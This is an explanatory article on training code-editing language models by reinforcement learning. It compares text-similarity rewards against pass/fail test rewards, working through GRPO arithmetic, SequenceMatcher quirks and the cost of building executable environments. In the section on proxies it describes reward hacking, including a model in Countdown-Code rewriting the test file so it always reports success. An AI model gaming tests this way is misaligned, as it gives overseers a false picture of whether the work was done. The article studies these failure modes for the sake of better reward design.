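# Similarity rewards and test rewards for training code-editing models

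## What is being trained, and why is there a choice of reward?

A code-editing model is a language model that reads a problem description and existing source code, then returns a change to that code. Several research groups now train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

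The scoring program can compare the text of the model's change with the fix that human developers accepted and return a number between 0 and 1, called the similarity reward. Or it can apply the change, run the project's tests, and return 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise, called the test reward. The choice became prominent when Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model at Meta on text similarity, without ever running the edited code during training.

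### From issue to patch

The data comes from GitHub, a site where programmers host software projects. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer submits a fix as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses these issues and fixes to test language models. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write the change itself.

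The change takes the form of a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, file by file. A short real one comes from the web framework Django. The issue complains that the function for checking a login queries the database even when the username is missing. The developers' fix, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), adds two lines just before the query:

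```
+ if username is None or password is None:
+     return
```

Most fixes are bigger. In the tasks that Jimenez and colleagues collected, the developers' patch changes an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. The average issue is about 195 words long and the average codebase has about 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to make the change.

Training systems differ in how much of that search they leave to the model. Wei and colleagues put the full text of the files that need changes into the prompt, along with some related files that don't. In early experiments without the related files, the model learned to edit every file it saw. The model reasons in writing and then gives search-and-replace edits, which a program converts into a patch. Other systems let the model work as an agent that opens files and runs commands over many turns before it settles on a patch. In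 both designs, a rollout is one complete attempt, from the first word to the final patch.

### What a merged pull request supplies

A merged pull request always contains the developers' own change, called the reference patch (or, in some papers, the oracle or gold patch). The pull request only sometimes comes with usable tests. The developer may not have written any, the project may no longer install, or the tests may give different results from one run to the next.

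*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for finding usable pull requests. It splits each pull request by file name into a test patch and a solution patch. It adds the new tests to the old code and runs the whole suite, then adds the developers' fix and runs the suite again. It keeps a task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing and three repetitions give the same results. The pipeline kept 32,079 of about 580,000 candidates, all of which already included changes to test files. It dropped some candidates because their issue descriptions were unclear, so missing or broken tests do not explain the whole loss.

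Other collections shrank similarly. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests and ended with 2,294 tasks. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), 33.3 million pull requests yielded either 717,122 or 807,693 runnable tasks (the paper gives both numbers), a little over 2 percent. Installation failures alone can eliminate most pull requests. For the benchmark in *SWE-Compass* (2025), automatic builds succeeded for around 2 percent of the selected pull requests, and repairs by 30 expert annotators raised the share that survived to about 8 percent.

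The similarity reward is practical because it doesn't require tests, so far more training data is available. Jimenez and colleagues dropped the requirement for tests when they gathered training data, and collected 19,000 issue-patch pairs from 37 further projects. Wei and colleagues had around 11 million pull requests after their first round of filtering. They selected bug fixes with a linked issue from that set, and didn't need to install any of the projects. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) nonetheless recommend running the tests as the main reward wherever a project has them, with similarity as an auxiliary signal.

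### The training loop

Both rewards can work with the same learning procedure, usually a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The model attempts the same task several times. Because it picks its words partly at random, the rollouts differ.
2. The scoring program gives each rollout a reward.
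3. The procedure converts each reward into an advantage, which expresses how far the rollout lies above or below the average of its group.
4. The procedure changes the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

The updated model then makes new attempts. Wei and colleagues ran 1,600 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. That comes to about 819,000 rollouts, and each one needed a score.

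For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Django issue. The patches and scores below are invented, but the arithmetic is GRPO's.

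| Rollout | Similarity | Advantage | Tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the developers' two lines, but with "and" in place of "or" | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Adds the two lines after the database query | 0.7 | +0.47 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Moves the query into a block that runs only if username and password are both present | 0.4 | −0.94 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Edits an unrelated function | 0.4 | −0.94 | 0 | −0.58 |

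With "and", the function still queries the database when the username is missing and the password is there, so the bug remains. Moving the query into a block fixes the bug but requires re-indenting several existing lines, so the patch looks little like the developers'. The similarity scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.212, so the top rollout gets (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.212 = 1.41. The test scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Training on similarity would push the model towards the broken patch and away from the working one, while training on tests would do the reverse.

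GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, whether that token helped or hurt. Two mechanisms limit each update. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. The older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

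Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a task if all rollouts in the group get the same score, because every numerator is zero. Only relative differences within the group count, so a test reward of −1 for failure and 1 for success produces the same advantages as 0 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages of rare results. With a test reward and 16 rollouts, a single success gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas each of eight successes gets 1.0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division because the division gives extra weight to tasks whose rollouts nearly all get the same result. Dropping it would also weaken the signal from hard tasks that the model has only just begun to solve. The single success would then get 0.94, and each of the eight would get 0.5.

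### What "dense" can mean

Writers often call the similarity reward dense and the test reward sparse. The words run together three separate properties of a reward.

Rewards can differ in their range of values, their timing and their source of evidence. The similarity reward is graded, so it can be 0.31 or 0.87, while the test reward is binary. A procedure can score a rollout once, at the end, or score each step along the way. *DeepSeekMath* covers both, calling them outcome supervision and process supervision. In reinforcement learning generally, "dense" means that rewards arrive often. Neither reward here is dense in that sense, because both give a single score when the rollout is over. The evidence for a reward can come from a comparison of texts or from the behaviour of running code.

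A reward can be graded or binary whether it comes from running code or comparing text. The reward in CodeRL, an earlier program-writing system, came from running code and, according to Masud and colleagues, used graded penalties. The exact-match reward compares text but is binary, giving 1 if the model's patch is identical to the reference patch and 0 otherwise. In the best-known result in favour of similarity, Wei and colleagues compared their similarity reward with exact matching. Neither reward runs a test, so the experiment provides evidence about graded versus binary scores, but not about whether comparing text or running code trains models better.

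### SWE-bench Verified

Most studies of these rewards evaluate the trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the collection of Jimenez and colleagues. To select them, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw in the problem description or the tests, which eliminated 68.3 percent of the tasks. A patch resolves a task if it passes the tests that the project developers' fix turned from failing to passing, as well as tests that passed both before and after that fix, which guard against new damage. The model never sees either set of tests. The resolve rate is the percentage of tasks resolved, so one percentage point is five tasks.

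On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, citing tests that reject correct fixes and signs that leading models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". Scores also date quickly. Wei and colleagues reported 41.0 percent in February 2025, then the best for a model under 100 billion parameters, and a year later the top score was 80.9 percent. Scores from these studies are useful for comparing training methods but are a poor guide to the state of the art. They are most informative when two models share a starting point and a test procedure and differ only in the reward, because both then face the same faulty tests and began with the same exposure to the tasks.

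### Two proxies for a fixed bug

Trainers want to reward a patch that fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. No program can check that in general, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity they expect to correlate with this goal.

The similarity reward measures how closely a patch matches one of many possible fixes, regardless of how the code behaves. It can be high for a patch that differs from a correct one by a single word that breaks it, and low for a correct patch that solves the problem differently. Wei and colleagues list the low reward for correct but different patches as a limitation of their method, since it may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions. The test reward does depend on behaviour, but only in the situations that someone wrote a test for. A wrong patch can pass because no test covers the case it gets wrong, and a correct one can fail because a test requires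 a detail that was never mentioned in the issue.

Training makes whatever scores well more common, including whatever scores well by mistake, so occasional wrong scores can do more harm than they would if the errors were random. The result is called reward hacking, which means that the measured reward rises without the model doing the task the reward was meant to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a reward function hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward. Neither definition requires the model to intend this.

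For test rewards, *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines a rollout as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, a definition that a program can apply. In that paper's small coding environment, a model can hack the reward by rewriting the test file so that it always reports success. The definition fits the similarity reward less well, because a patch seldom matches the reference exactly and there is no passing score. For that reward, the sign of hacking is that average similarity rises during training while the share of bugs the model really fixes stays flat or falls.

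## How does a similarity reward score an edit?

A similarity score depends on which two texts the scoring program compares and on how it compares them. For the comparison, Wei and colleagues took a ready-made tool, `SequenceMatcher`, which comes with the programming language Python. Their reward function adds one rule, for responses in the wrong format:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the response has the wrong format} \\ \text{similarity to the reference patch} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

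A correctly formatted response names a file, quotes the existing lines to change and gives their replacements. Every such response scores between 0 and 1, so even a very bad patch scores higher than a malformed one.

The penalty for a malformed response can outweigh the differences between patches in a group. Suppose three patches have similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and a fourth response is malformed. GRPO gives the three patches advantages of +0.45, +0.57 and +0.70, and the malformed response −1.72, so training reinforces all three patches almost regardless of their quality. Without the malformed response, they would get −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The model therefore learns mainly format at first, and the differences between patches don't affect training much until malformed responses are rare.

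### Longest match first

`SequenceMatcher` resembles an algorithm that Ratcliff and Obershelp published in the late 1980s as "gestalt pattern matching". Peters, in *difflib*, the documentation for the module that contains it, sets out the method:

1. Find the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both texts. If several runs tie, take the one that starts earliest in the first text.
2. Repeat the search on the pieces to the left of that run, and separately on the pieces to its right.
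3. Stop when the remaining pieces have no character in common.

If *M* is the number of characters in all the matching runs and *T* is the total length of the two texts together, the score is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

The score is the share of characters that have a match in the other text, so identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0.

For example, a condition on *x*, which is always an integer, should accept zero but is mistakenly written as `if x > 0:`. The developers fix it by changing the line to `if x >= 0:`. One model changes the line to `if x >= 1:`, which for integers is equivalent to the buggy line. Another model changes it to `if not x < 0:`, which is equivalent to the developers' fix.

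For `if x >= 1:`, the longest common run is `if x >= `, which is 8 characters including the final space. The colon adds one more, so *M* is 9. Both lines have 10 characters, so the score is 18/20 = 0.90.

For `if not x < 0:`, three runs of 3 characters tie for longest, and `if ` is matched first because it starts earliest. To its right, the longest common run is ` 0:`, also 3 characters. Between those two runs, the lines share `x `, which is 2 characters including the space. The operators `>=` and `<` share no characters, so *M* is 8. The lines have 10 and 13 characters, so the score is 16/23 = 0.70.

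| New line | Effect for integer *x* | New line alone | With the deleted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if x >= 0:` | The developers' fix | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `if x >= 1:` | Bug remains | 18/20 = 0.90 | 42/44 = 0.95 |
| `if not x < 0:` | Bug fixed | 16/23 = 0.70 | 40/47 = 0.85 |

The failed fix scores higher because the score counts matching characters, and the character that matters most for behaviour gets no more weight than a space. The same thing happens with the Django fix from the previous section if a model copies the developers' condition but writes "and" instead of "or". The developers' line has 40 characters, the model's has 41, and 38 match, so the broken condition scores (2 × 38)/(40 + 41) = 76/81 = 0.94.

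A similarity reward also compares comments. Suppose the developers put a 60-character comment above their corrected line, and a model writes the same line without the comment. All 10 characters of code match, but the two versions have 80 characters in total, so the score is 2 × 10/80 = 0.25. A model can't predict the wording of most comments from an issue, and a long comment can affect the score more than the fix it explains.

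`SequenceMatcher` can also compare whole lines instead of characters, as programs that display changes usually do. In the example, neither attempted line equals the developers' line, so both attempts would score 0 on the new line alone and 0.5 with the deleted line included. Comparing characters lets the reward give partial credit within a line, which in this case favours the wrong patch.

### How shared text lifts the score

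The full version of each of the three patches above also deletes the buggy line, so it begins with a minus sign, `if x > 0:`, a line break and the plus sign that introduces the new line. These 12 characters match in every comparison and raise *M* by 12 and *T* by 24, so 18/20 becomes 42/44 and 16/23 becomes 40/47.

Unchanged lines around the edit have a larger effect. Patches usually come as unified diffs, a format that by default includes three lines of surrounding code before and after each change, as Peters notes. If each of those six lines has 32 characters, the failed fix's score rises to 426/428, or 0.995, and the correct one's to 424/431, or 0.984.

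GRPO's advantage formula removes much of the effect of this lift. If the three patches from the table form one group, their advantages are +1.06, +0.27 and −1.34 when scored on the new line alone, and +1.04, +0.31 and −1.35 when the deleted line is included. The lift therefore hardly changes what the model learns from these patches, but it makes average similarities hard to compare between training runs. Averages of 0.95 in one run and 0.85 in another may differ only because the programs included different amounts of context.

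Shared text also helps show whether the model edited the right place. A model that edits the wrong function deletes different lines and includes different context lines, so it loses the matches that the three patches above got just by editing the right function. Much of a typical patch's credit is therefore for finding the right place, which is worth rewarding but is little evidence of whether the model understood the bug.

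Even separately written code has a lot in common. Peters (2021), in *possible wrong result for difflib.SequenceMatcher.ratio()*, went through the matches between two C++ programs that scored 0.563, where a user had expected about 0.2. The largest match he listed near the start was a 73-character opening with the standard `#include` lines and `int main()`. He also listed single letters, such as an "r", that happened to occur in both programs. The documentation's rule of thumb is that a score above 0.6 indicates a close match, which is a low threshold for source code.

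### Moved code and the order of the texts

The matching runs have to appear in the same order in both texts. After the program finds the longest run, it compares the text before that run only with the text before it in the other version, and does the same for the text after, so code that has moved from one side of the run to the other gets no credit.

Suppose the developers wrote a 30-character statement followed by a 20-character one, and the model wrote the same two statements in reverse order. The program matches the longer statement, but the shorter one is to its right in one text and to its left in the other, so the program never compares the two copies. *M* is 30, *T* is 100, and the score is 0.60, even though the two patches behave identically if neither statement depends on the other. A model also loses points when it puts a correct helper function above its caller and the developers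 put theirs below.

The method never revisits a match, even if a different first choice would have led to more matches, so the result depends on which text comes first. Peters gives the example of "tide" and "diet". The words share four letters but no two-letter run, so every match is one letter long and the tie-breaking rule determines which letter is matched first. With "tide" first, the program matches the "t", which is the first letter of one word and the last of the other. No letters remain on the same side of the "t" in both words, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25. With "diet" first, the program matches the "d" and then finds an "e" to the right of it in both words, for a score of 4/8 = 0.50.

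Long runs of matching text seldom tie in length, so swapping the order of the two texts being compared should change the score less for real patches than for four-letter words. The order still has to be the same for every rollout in a group, because otherwise two identical patches could get different rewards.

Peters says the method does not find the smallest possible set of edits, but its matches tend to "look right" to people. That is a sensible aim for a tool that shows changes to a programmer. When its score is the reward, though, training reinforces whatever edits the tool scores highly.

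### The autojunk rule

`SequenceMatcher` has a default setting, `autojunk`, that can distort the score badly. If the second text has at least 200 items, the program labels any item whose repeats make up more than 1 percent of the text "popular" and treats it as junk. A popular item can extend a match that contains rarer items, but it can't start one.

The rule made sense for its original use, comparing code files as sequences of lines. According to an explanation quoted in *SequenceMatcher & autojunk*, it greatly speeds up that comparison, where a line like `else:` recurs constantly and means little. But when the items compared are single characters, any character that occurs four times in a 200-character text is popular. That includes the space and many of the common letters, which together make up much of the text.

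Python's developers and users have recorded how far the score can fall:

- Reedy (2010), in *Issue 2986*, compared a 700-character paragraph with an edited version of itself. The rule lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.88.
- An artificial case in *Issue 2986* compares 199 copies of the letter "y" with the same string after an added "x". The score should be 0.9975. Because the second text has exactly 200 characters, "y" becomes junk, no match can start, and the score is 0.
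- Jonathan and Peters (2022) discussed a pair of texts that scored 0.008. With the rule on, a short distinctive string became the longest match, although much longer ones existed.

Peters added in that discussion that it would have been better to have the rule off by default. A newer edition of Python's *difflib* documentation advises users to consider turning it off.

The average developers' patch in SWE-bench is far longer than 200 characters, so the default rule would apply to most tasks. The rule looks for junk characters only in the second text. If the program puts the reference patch second, at least every rollout in a group is scored with the same list of junk characters. If it puts the model's patch second, the list changes with each rollout, and the rule applies to a patch of 200 characters but not to one of 199. One extra character could then change the reward sharply for reasons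 unrelated to the bug.

Passing `autojunk=False` avoids all of this but makes the comparison slower. *Issue 2986* reports that comparing DNA sequences without the rule on an old Athlon 2800 computer took under 1 second for 1,000 letters, 2 seconds for 2,000 and 12 seconds for 6,000. DNA is an unfavourable case because each of its four letters matches in a great many places. Even so, the time grows faster than the length of the text, and Peters says that in the worst case it grows with the square of the length. Wei and colleagues do not mention the setting in the README, the introductory page for their released code. The rule is on by default, so anyone who rebuilds the reward from their description has to switch it off.

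### Comparing changes or whole files

The program could compare the finished file with the developers' finished file instead of comparing patches, but this is a problem because a bug fix usually leaves most of a file unchanged. *Excision Score* (2025) proposes a similarity measure for edits. It defines a revision as a purposeful edit that preserves a document's core semantics, which describes most bug fixes. It treats revision as a separate problem from rewriting or summarising, where the new text can differ much more from the old.

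If the reward compared whole files, a model could score well by leaving the code unchanged. In the earlier example, the untouched line `if x > 0:` shares 9 characters with the developers' line, and the two lines have 19 characters in total, so it scores 2 × 9 / 19 ≈ 0.95. This is higher than the score for the failed fix (0.90) or the correct one (0.70).

Peters' documentation compares the Java line `private Thread currentThread;` with `private volatile Thread currentThread;` and gets a similarity of 0.866. The word `volatile` ensures that one thread of a program sees the changes another thread makes to a variable. Adding it can be an entire bug fix, yet the line without it is already 87 percent similar to the corrected one.

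In a long file the numbers crowd together near 1. Suppose a file has 10,000 characters and the developers' fix adds 60. A no-op patch, which leaves the file unchanged, scores 20,000/20,060, or 0.997. Now suppose a model makes a real attempt and adds 60 characters, of which 20 match the developers' text. It scores 20,040/20,120, or 0.996. If *n* is the number of characters the model adds and *m* the number that match, the attempt beats the no-op patch only if

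$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{10{,}000}{20{,}060} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

About half of what a model adds would have to match the reference edit for its patch to score as well as making no change. In a group of two, GRPO would give the no-op patch an advantage of +1 and the attempted edit −1, even if the no-op patch scored only 0.001 higher.

Comparing changes removes this problem. A no-op patch has no added or removed lines to match, so the formula scores it 0 against any non-empty reference patch. A model can still exploit the score in other ways.

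The code that Wei and colleagues released has three scoring functions, which differ in the form of their input:

| Function | Input |
|---|---|
| `calculate_search_replace_reward` | The original files, the developers' finished files, and the model's response with search-and-replace edits |
| `calculate_reward_unidiff` | Two lists of unified diffs, one from the developers and one from the model |
| `calculate_reward` | The original files, the developers' finished files and the model's finished files, whatever editing format the model used |

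The paper uses the search-and-replace function. In the README's toy example, the developers edit the first line of a two-line sorting function to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function takes and returns. The search-and-replace function receives the developers' version as a complete file and the model's version as an edit to a single line, and the reward is 1.0. It must reduce both versions to changes before comparing them, or the difference in form would lower the score. The general function also starts from complete files, along with the original code needed to work out what changed.

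The type hints in that example do not affect how the function sorts, so an ordinary test of its output would pass with or without them. A similarity reward can give credit for edits like this one and for changes to documentation, which a test reward would also miss.

Wei and colleagues caution that they refactored the code heavily before releasing it and that it may not match the version they used internally. The functions show the design of the reward, but readers can't use them to confirm every detail of the training run.

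### Patches that touch several files

When a fix changes more than one file, the program has to combine the comparisons into one score. It could join all the changes into one text and score that, or score each file separately and average the scores, and this choice can affect the final score more than the model's edit does.

Suppose the developers changed 900 characters in one file and 100 in another, and a model reproduces the large change exactly but omits the small one. Scoring the joined changes gives 1,800/1,900, or about 0.95. Scoring each file separately gives 1 and 0, which average 0.50. Joining gives the most weight to the file with the most changed text, while averaging gives a one-line correction the same weight as a long rewrite. If fixing the bug requires changes to both files, the lower score is more accurate.

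The average also depends on which files are counted. Suppose the model reproduces the developers' changes to two files but also adds 100 characters to a third file that they left alone. The third file scores 0, so the average over all three files is 0.67. The average over only the developers' two files is 1.00, so a reward based on it would not penalize the model for editing every file, a habit that Wei and colleagues saw in their early experiments.

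The released functions take input organised by file and return a single reward. Wei and colleagues do not state in the README the rule for combining files, so a replication that picks a different rule could train on noticeably different scores even if it uses the same formula for each pair of texts.

### Syntax trees and data flow

Researchers had measured the similarity of programs in more elaborate ways well before this, and some had used those measures as rewards. The best known is CodeBLEU. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. CodeBLEU takes a weighted average of four parts:

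- ordinary BLEU, applied to the code;
- a version of BLEU in which the programming language's keywords count for more;
- the overlap of syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of a program, such as a comparison inside a condition inside a function;
- the overlap of data flow, which records where the value of each variable comes from.

The tree and data-flow parts can recognise some equivalent code that a character comparison misses. If the developers write `total = total + n` and a model writes `s = s + n`, only 7 characters match and `SequenceMatcher` gives 14/26 = 0.54. But the two lines have the same structure and the same flow of values. If the model renames the variable everywhere, the program behaves the same, and these two parts can give it full credit. PPOCoder, an earlier program-writing system, used both kinds of overlap in its reward, along with signals from compiling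 and testing the code.

CodeBLEU's tree and data-flow comparisons don't solve the problem in the integer example. The tree comparison leaves out names and values, so `x >= 1` and `x >= 0` have the same structure and the failed fix gets full marks. The correct fix loses some because it has an extra "not". The data-flow comparison doesn't separate them either, because every version tests the same *x* from the same source. Any measure that ignores superficial differences depends on a rule, set in advance, for which differences are superficial. The rule here excludes the digit that causes the bug.

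Comparing trees also requires a parser, a program that works out the code's grammatical structure. A patch consists of fragments, often half a statement or the inside of a loop, and many of them can't be parsed alone. The scoring program would have to parse the complete function or file, including all the unchanged code that a comparison of patches leaves out, and it would need a parser for each programming language in the data. `SequenceMatcher` avoids these requirements because it accepts any two strings. Wei and colleagues call their reward "lightweight", which was a considerable practical advantage at the scale of their training run.

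## How does a test reward score an edit, and what does it cost?

A test reward depends on how the project behaves with the patch applied, so the scoring program needs a runnable copy of the project. This requirement accounts for most of the difference in cost between the two rewards.

### From patch to pass or fail

Scoring one patch takes four steps:

1. Start a container, an isolated environment that holds the project's code and the software it depends on. Most systems use Docker, which starts containers from a stored copy called an image.
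2. Apply the model's patch.
3. Add the developers' new tests and run every required test.
4. Return 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

In languages such as C++, the program also has to rebuild the project after step 2, because otherwise the tests would run the old version.

The required tests fall into the same two groups as in SWE-bench Verified: fail-to-pass tests, which the developers' fix turns from failing to passing, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after it. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, accept a task only if at least one test from the pull request fails without the fix, all the failing ones pass with it, and none that passed at first fails afterwards. If *F* is the set of fail-to-pass tests and *P* the set of pass-to-pass tests, the reward is

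$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F \cup P \text{ passes within the time limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how the company and the Agentica project trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with a faster version of this rule. They ran only a selected sample of each task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and they allowed five minutes, compared with 30 in the official SWE-bench evaluation. A patch gets 1 if it passes every selected test in time and 0 otherwise. Both shortcuts make the reward less accurate, since a patch can break a test outside the sample and still get 1, and a correct patch can get 0 because the project's tests are slow.

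Systems differ on how to treat an agent that never submits its work. *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training agents that use tools, gives a reward of 0 unless the agent finishes normally and passes all the tests. Together AI instead drops a rollout from the update if it runs out of steps, context or time (20 minutes), even if its patch would pass. An agent can stumble on a correct patch early and then edit random files, and a reward of 1 would reinforce those edits too. A reward of 0 pushes the model away from the rollout whenever another rollout in its group succeeds, while dropping the rollout pushes the model in neither direction.

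### The three candidate lines again

In the earlier example, the condition `if x > 0:` should also accept zero, where *x* is an integer. Suppose the project already has two tests, which check that the condition accepts 5 and rejects −3, and the developers' pull request adds a test that it accepts 0. The new test fails on the buggy line and passes after the fix, so it is fail-to-pass. The two old tests pass both before and after the fix, so they are pass-to-pass.

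| New line | Accepts 0 | Accepts 5 | Rejects −3 | Test reward | Similarity (new line alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if x >= 0:` | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1.00 |
| `if x >= 1:` | fail | pass | pass | 0 | 0.90 |
| `if not x < 0:` | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 0.70 |

The test reward reverses the order of the failed fix and the correct one. If the three patches form one group, GRPO gives the failed fix an advantage of −1.41 and the other two patches +0.71 each. With the similarity reward, the failed fix got +0.27 and the correct one −1.34.

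If a model deletes the condition, the code would accept 0 and pass the new test. But it would also accept −3 and fail a pass-to-pass test, so the reward is 0. Changing the condition to `if x >= -1:` is also wrong, but it would score 1 because none of the three tests checks −1.

The reward also discards much of the information in the test results. The failed fix passes two of the three tests but gets the same 0 as a patch that stops the whole project from starting.

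### Reading the test results

Test software prints its results in formats that differ between languages and sometimes between projects. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model write a parser, a small program that turns the raw output into a list of tests and their results, for each project. If the parser failed on further output, the model wrote a new one, up to five times. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes a similar method.

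In *SWE-Universe*, an agent writes one script per task, and the reward depends on the script's exit code (the number a program returns when it ends) rather than on a parser. The script must fail on the old code and succeed on the fixed code. It may run the developers' tests or, if those are hard to start, new tests that the agent writes. Some rewards therefore depend on tests that no developer reviewed.

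The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that checking exit codes or glancing at the output can approve an environment in which the intended tests never ran. In *SWE-Universe*, some of the agents' scripts searched the source files for the developers' new code without running anything. Such a script distinguishes the old version from the fixed one, but as a reward it would be a crude text comparison that rejects a correct patch written differently.

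The team added a detector, a language model, to reject scripts that only search text. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the two versions apart for 85.0 percent of them. That share fell to 77.8 percent after the detector rejected the text searches.

### Fixes without tests

The scoring program can't do any of this without a fail-to-pass test, and most fixes arrive without one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, counted them in Python projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They collected 610,804 pull requests from 11,854 projects and kept those with a usable description and a small change, confined to between one and five Python files. Of the 364,628 that remained, 102,494 also changed tests, which is 28.11 percent. (One passage of the paper gives this as the share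 without tests, but the counts show that it is the share with them.)

The figure seems to hold more widely. Badertdinov and colleagues started from 29.5 million pull requests of all kinds, with no minimum number of stars, and found tests in 29 percent. Many of the projects behind the other pull requests probably have large test suites. But if every existing test passed before the fix, the suite gives an unchanged project the same score as a repaired one.

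A pull request with tests still has a long way to go before a model can train on it. SWE-rebench V2 lost candidates at each of these stages:

| What remains after each stage | Pull requests | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Those with tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Those that also have a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Those in projects that meet the popularity and activity thresholds | 583,809 | 21,692 |
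| Those where a fail-to-pass test ran | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Those with a clear issue description | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Those with the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The pipeline loses the largest share of candidates when it tries to run the code, with about one in 14 surviving. The requirement for a linked issue removes the next largest share, but a similarity reward can involve the same loss, since the model still needs a description of the problem and Wei and colleagues also required a linked issue. The losses specific to the test reward are the missing tests (a factor of 3.4) and the failed runs (a factor of 14). Multiplied together, they suggest that this pipeline gets very roughly one executable task for every 50 that a similarity reward could use.

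### How much data each reward can use

The similarity reward also needs preparation, all of it text processing. Wei and colleagues copied 4.6 million repositories and matched them with GitHub's activity records from January 2015 to August 2024, which gave them 24 million merged pull requests. They removed changes made by bots, empty or enormous changes, and changes that only updated version numbers, leaving the pool of about 11 million. They also used a 70-billion-parameter model to pick the related files for the prompts.

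By contrast, Together AI had about 4,500 executable tasks for training DeepSWE with a test reward.

The similarity reward made a pool of eleven million items available, about 2,400 times DeepSWE's 4,500 problems, but this compares raw material with finished tasks. In the best-known experiment with the similarity reward, Wei and colleagues trained on a smaller selection from the pool and don't report its size. Training ran for 1,600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw at most 51,200 different problems. That upper limit is about 11 times DeepSWE's total and less than half a percent of the pool.

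*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) allows a more direct comparison because it released both kinds of data. It has 2,438 tasks with working environments, from 11 Python projects, and about 27 times as many issues without environments (64,689, from 358 projects).

### Automatic environment building

People set up the environments for the early collections largely by hand. Even with a language model's help, one image takes about seven minutes of human work, according to an estimate that Xu and colleagues cite. At that rate, 10,000 images would take nearly 1,200 hours.

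The first SWE-rebench pipeline replaced manual setup with a language model that read files such as the README, wrote a list of installation commands, and revised it if the installation or the tests failed. The commands worked for at least one task in 31 percent of the projects. SWE-rebench V2 instead uses an agent that works inside the container, tries commands and reacts to the errors. In a comparison on 103 projects in ten languages, the earlier fixed procedure reproduced a manual setup in 12.1 percent of single attempts, and the best agent did so in 27.1 percent. With ten attempts per project, the agent's figure rose to 62.7 percent.

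They nonetheless allowed only one attempt per project in the full run, to get through more projects, and about 20 percent succeeded. Part of the loss in the table above therefore comes from this limit, and a team that allowed retries could recover some of it. Other failures are harder to fix by retrying, such as when a project needs private credentials.

Later papers report higher success rates. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a rise from 16.5 to 57.2 percent after its team gave the builder more help with installing dependencies and starting the tests. In *SWE-Universe*, the agent can switch the project between its buggy and fixed states and test its own script on both, which raised success on a held-out set from 82.6 to 94 percent. The rate in full production was 75.9 percent. These percentages can't be used to rank the systems because they come from different starting pools,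 and some count projects while others count pull requests.

The number of tasks has grown quickly. *daVinci-Env* (2026) contributes another large collection, called OpenSWE.

| Source | Executable tasks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-rebench (2025) | 21,336 | 3,468 Python projects |
| *GLM-5* (2026) | over 10,000 | thousands of projects, 9 languages |
| Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | 32,079 | 3,617 projects, 20 languages |
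| *daVinci-Env* (2026) | 45,300 | 12,800 projects |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) | over 100,000 | 12 languages |
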